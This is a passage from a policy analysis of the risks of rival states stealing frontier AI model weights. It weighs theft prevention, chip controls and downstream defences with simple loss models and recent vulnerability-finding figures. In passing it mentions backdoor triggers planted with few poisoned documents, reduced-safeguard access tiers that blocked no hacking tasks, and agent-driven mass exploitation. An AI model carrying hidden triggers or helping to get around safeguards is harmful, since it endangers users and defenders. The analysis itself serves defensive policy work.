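Here p is the chance of a theft, S is the harm from small-fleet uses, and M is the harm from mass uses if the thief had all the chips it wanted. The thief's actual chips allow only a share s of M. Weight security lowers p, and chip controls lower s.

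The next table uses p = 0.3, S = 20 and M = 100. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them.

| | No chip shortage (s = 1) | Strong chip controls (s = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 36 | 9 |
| Part from small-fleet uses | 6 (one-sixth) | 6 (two-thirds) |
| Saved by halving p | 18 | 4.5 |
| Saved by halving s | 15 | 1.5 |

Strong chip controls raise the small-fleet share of the loss from a sixth to two-thirds, because they reduce only the loss from uses that need many chips. But they also cut the total from 36 to 9, so halving the chance of a theft then reduces the loss by 4.5 instead of 18. A country with strong chip controls therefore gains less from weight security than a country without them, even though chip controls can't reduce most of its remaining risk.

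In the table, halving p saves slightly more than halving s when there is no chip shortage, and three times as much under strong controls. A government that already has strong controls should therefore prefer better security to even tighter controls if the two cost about the same.

Much of the disagreement is about how S compares with s × M. In this example, small-fleet uses cause most of the loss under strong controls if S is more than 10. Someone who thinks AI matters mainly through economic growth might set S at 2, in which case small-fleet uses would cause a sixth of the loss. Someone who fears an attack on a widely used cipher might set S at 100, and small-fleet uses would then cause 91 percent of it.

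The value of s is uncertain too, because it may not equal the thief's share of chips. If the harm from mass uses grew with the square root of the number of chips, as in the earlier example of two fleets, s would be 0.32 instead of 0.1. The expected loss under strong controls would then be about 16, with less than 40 percent of it from small-fleet uses.

### Would a chip shortage encourage theft?

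The model treats p and s as independent, which may be wrong. A shortage of chips gives a country more reason to steal a model, because it then doesn't have to train one, but also less reason, because it can't run the stolen model widely. The second effect is why Ord expects heavy inference to make stolen weights less valuable.

With the numbers in the table, chip controls would reduce the expected loss from 36 to 30 even if they made a theft certain. But if small-fleet uses are very dangerous, with S at 100, the expected loss is 60 without controls, and strong controls would increase it if they raised the chance of a theft from 0.3 to more than about 0.55.

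Lohn gives other reasons to think China's motives are mixed. Beijing may not want to rely on American models, because their developers could build in a political outlook or a hidden trigger. He cites research in which 250 documents were enough to plant such a trigger. That worry would matter a great deal to a ministry running its daily work on a stolen model, but less to hackers, who can test whether an exploit works before they use it.

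### What a theft adds to a rival's own models

S should count only the harm that a rival couldn't do with the models it already has. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind after testing it in April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

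If the gap is seven months, a government that steals a model on the day of its release gains seven months before its own companies' models can do roughly the same things. If it steals the model three months later, it gains four.

Countries without leading AI companies aren't much further behind, since they can download open-weight models. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. So Russia or Iran would also gain only months from a theft, provided it had enough chips to run the open model.

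The gap in hacking ability is similar. AISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. It did about as well as closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks, and about as well as those from seven months earlier on the simulated attacks. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

These figures probably understate what a thief could gain, because they compare released models and a thief might take an unreleased one. They can also hide sudden jumps in ability. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest jumps in hacking skill AISI had seen.

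The difference can be large. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and other models on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The best American models wrote exploits that could run any code the attacker chose for 20 of the flaws on average, while K3 did so for none.

K3 did better at attacking a simulated company network, a 32-step job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two best models finished in six and seven out of ten. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison is close to the one a thief would care about.

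A government can partly make up for a weaker model by making more attempts. If K3's true success rate on that network is one in ten, ten independent attempts have a 65 percent chance of at least one success. The simulated network had no defenders, though, and on a real network, failed attempts might expose the attacker. Repetition helps more in searching for flaws, which the attacker can do privately, but only if the model can do the task at all.

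### Distilled models and cheap ones

A distilled model may be a poor substitute for a stolen one in this kind of work. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is so far behind at writing exploits. One plausible reason is that Anthropic's classifiers block dangerous requests, so a distiller using the public service collects few responses to them. Someone with the weights could generate as many as they wanted.

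The gap may also grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and the crackdown on distillation. Chip controls would then make each theft more valuable. If S grew in proportion to the gap, it would rise from 20 to about 26 as the gap widened from seven months to nine. The expected loss under strong controls would rise from 9 to almost 11, still far below 36.

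But attackers already have models good enough for ordinary hacking. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes an August 2026 attack on a print-management program used by schools and offices. One person directed a few hundred AI agents, which wrote exploits for two flaws that had become public four days earlier. The agents broke into their first target in under four hours, and eventually into 395 organisations in 48 countries.

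The attack used a cheap open-weight model, and a few hundred agents could run on about one server with eight recent chips, so neither chip controls nor better protection of American weights would have prevented it. Ezra and Zhang write for the newsletter of the venture capital firm a16z, but the count of victims comes from GreyNoise, a security company.

### The value of a few months

Preventing a theft only delays rivals' access to a capability. Anthropic expected in May 2026 that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best models before attackers have anything similar. A theft shortens that time, and how much this matters depends on how fast defenders work.

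Suppose a new model can find a set of serious flaws, and defenders repair a fixed share of the remaining ones each month. A rival can get the model after one month by stealing it, or take seven months to build an equally capable one.

| Share repaired each month | Flaws left after one month (theft) | Flaws left after seven months (no theft) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 93% | 6 points |
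| 10% | 90% | 48% | 42 points |
| 20% | 80% | 21% | 59 points |

Preventing the theft hardly reduces the number of flaws the rival can use if defenders repair 1 percent of flaws a month, but it cuts that number by around half if they repair 10 or 20 percent. Weight security and faster repairs therefore make each other more valuable, at least over a gap of this length.

### Early access for defenders

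Project Glasswing is the main test of whether defenders can use the time. In its first month, Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous model. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws by July.

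Repairs have gone much more slowly in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. By late May, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a later count from Anthropic's public ledger. By 2 November the ledger listed 37,966 findings in open-source software, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. In the previous eight weeks, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

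That is about 0.6 percent in seven months, slower than the slowest row of the table. The true share is almost certainly higher, because Anthropic rarely updates the ledger and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, twice the number marked as fixed. Also, many findings may not need fixing. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and rated six others as minor.

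Companies that repair their own code do better. Anthropic says its customers used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The contrast suggests that early access protects a large software company much better than it protects the open-source code the company also relies on. Anthropic said in June that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

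In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier complains that Anthropic publishes too little for outsiders to check its claims. He also denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. If he is right, stealing Mythos would add little to a rival's ability to find flaws. It could still help the rival a lot in exploiting them, where the tests show a much larger difference between Mythos and other models.

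VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 flaws, and takes this as a sign that the danger is exaggerated. The low number is reassuring about the attackers of 2026, but a thief with a model much better at writing exploits might use more of the flaws. A careful spy might also use a flaw without anyone noticing.

Early access also creates a security risk. Anthropic now offers vetted security teams several levels of access with fewer safeguards. In a test of 50 hacking tasks, the safeguards blocked every task for ordinary users and 46 for teams with the basic level of access. They blocked none at the next level, where the model completed 34, the same number as without safeguards. A spy who got into one of those teams could do much of what someone who stole the weights could do, and weight security wouldn't prevent this. But Anthropic could monitor the account and close it.

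### Patches that arm attackers

A software patch protects only the machines where it is installed. Lohn warned in April 2026 that attackers can work out a flaw by studying its patch, then attack everyone who is slow to update. He said an American lead in finding flaws could therefore bring "a deluge of intrusion tools to our adversaries". Later events support his warning.

Google found an AI framework designed to turn security patches into exploits (Laurente-Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*). Ezra and Zhang report that two serious flaws in the web language PHP leaked in October before the fix was ready, and attackers were trying to use them 12 hours before the fix came out. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is measurably changing how quickly people find and exploit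 flaws.

Whether publishing a repair does more good than harm depends on two numbers. Let u be the share of machines still without the repair when attackers have a working exploit, and let q be the chance that attackers would have found the flaw anyway. If the developer publishes, a share u of the machines is exposed. If it stays silent, all of them are exposed with probability q. Publishing is therefore better when

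u < q

For example, if 30 percent of machines update too late and attackers have a 10 percent chance of finding the flaw themselves, holding back the repair is safer for now. If a stolen model raises that chance to 60 percent, publishing the repair is safer. A theft may also raise u, because a better model writes exploits faster, but attackers can already write them quickly with the models they have. Lohn's warning is therefore a weaker reason to hold back repairs after a theft than before one.

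Keeping software flaws secret until they are repaired is becoming harder in any case. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw before the repair was public, starting from only a rough idea of what it was about. Open-source projects usually prepare repairs in private, but a rumour may now be enough for others to find the flaw before the repair is released.

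Lohn wants to make patches safer and quicker to install, rather than stop looking for flaws. He wants people who report flaws to write and test more of the patches themselves, and he suggests longer notice periods when they report many flaws at once. He also wants defenders to use AI to install patches as well as write them. Testing matters because a bad patch can crash computers, and The Hacker News notes that AI-written patches can introduce new flaws.

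Some defences don't depend on knowing the flaw. Lohn says most major past intrusions came from basic failures, such as default passwords, unencrypted data and logins that need only a password. AI could search a network for these failures and guide the network's owner through fixing them. These fixes wouldn't stop every attack with a stolen model, but they would make it harder for an attacker to get far after breaking in.

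### Ciphers, materials and monitoring

A weak cryptographic scheme is easy to replace before anyone relies on it, as with HAWK. Flaws in cryptographic software are also fairly easy to repair. Mythos Preview found one in wolfSSL, a library used by billions of devices, that would have let an attacker create convincing fake bank websites. The developers could fix it with an update.

A weakness in a widely used cipher is much worse, because replacing the cipher takes years and no later defence can protect messages a spy has already recorded. If a stolen model found such a weakness before the developer did, the defenders might not know they had to act.

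The main obstacle to making weapons may be physical. A stolen model can't supply enriched uranium, dangerous pathogens or restricted chemicals, so controls on these materials still work after a theft. The controls work best against terrorists and small states. A major power may already have the materials or be able to make them, in which case the controls do little to make the model's advice less useful.

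Other proposals focus on where people use AI. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export-Control the Future* compares AI to malware and argues for strengthening and monitoring the systems in use instead of relying on chip restrictions. Chatham House wants several layers of control, including limits on what users can ask a model and checks on who can access it through the cloud.

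A thief that runs stolen weights on its own chips avoids the developer's monitoring and query limits, which is another reason to prevent the theft. Strengthening the targets' defences works against any attacker, whether it stole, downloaded or built its model.

The best argument against relying mainly on weight security is that no developer can yet keep out a determined state, so some harm will remain however much developers spend. In the model, halving S under strong chip controls saves 3, while halving p saves 4.5. But the work of reducing S also protects against attacks like the one on the print-management program, which the formula leaves out because no weights were stolen.

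### Which defence matters most for each use

The next table compares the three kinds of defence against a rival like China, which has good models of its own and many chips, though far fewer than the United States.

| Use | Preventing theft | Limiting chips | Limiting harm afterwards | Most important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking through known flaws | Little effect, because open models can do it | Almost none | Faster updates and basic security | Limiting harm |
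| Finding and exploiting new flaws in well-defended software | Denies the rival the best model for some months | Limits the number of searches | Early access, if owners install the repairs | Preventing theft |
| Breaking a widely used cipher | Delays a discovery that may need the best model | Almost none | Replacement takes years and can't protect old messages | Preventing theft |
| Reading the files on a few thousand people | Little effect, because the rival's own models can read | Almost none | Encryption and tighter access to the files | Limiting harm |
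| Advising a weapons programme | Helps if the rival's own models give worse advice | Almost none | Controls on materials, which are weak against a major power | Preventing theft |
| Writing training data for a new model | Denies the rival the best teacher | Delays the new model and limits its use | Very little | Preventing theft |
| Developing a successor | Denies the rival a better starting point | Slows experiments and training | Very little | Limiting chips |
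| AI labour or surveillance across a whole country | Little effect if the rival's own models are nearly as good | Limits it directly | Very little | Limiting chips |

The row on weapons is the least certain because it depends on whether a model's advice would solve a problem the specialists couldn't solve themselves. For a small group without materials, controls on materials would matter most.

The rows on new flaws and ciphers depend on how far the stolen model is ahead of the rival's own. Once the rival's model can write exploits as well as Mythos Preview, stealing Mythos Preview adds almost nothing, and the main defence becomes the fixes that owners have already installed. The developer will probably have a better model by then, and preventing its theft will matter for whatever new things it can do.
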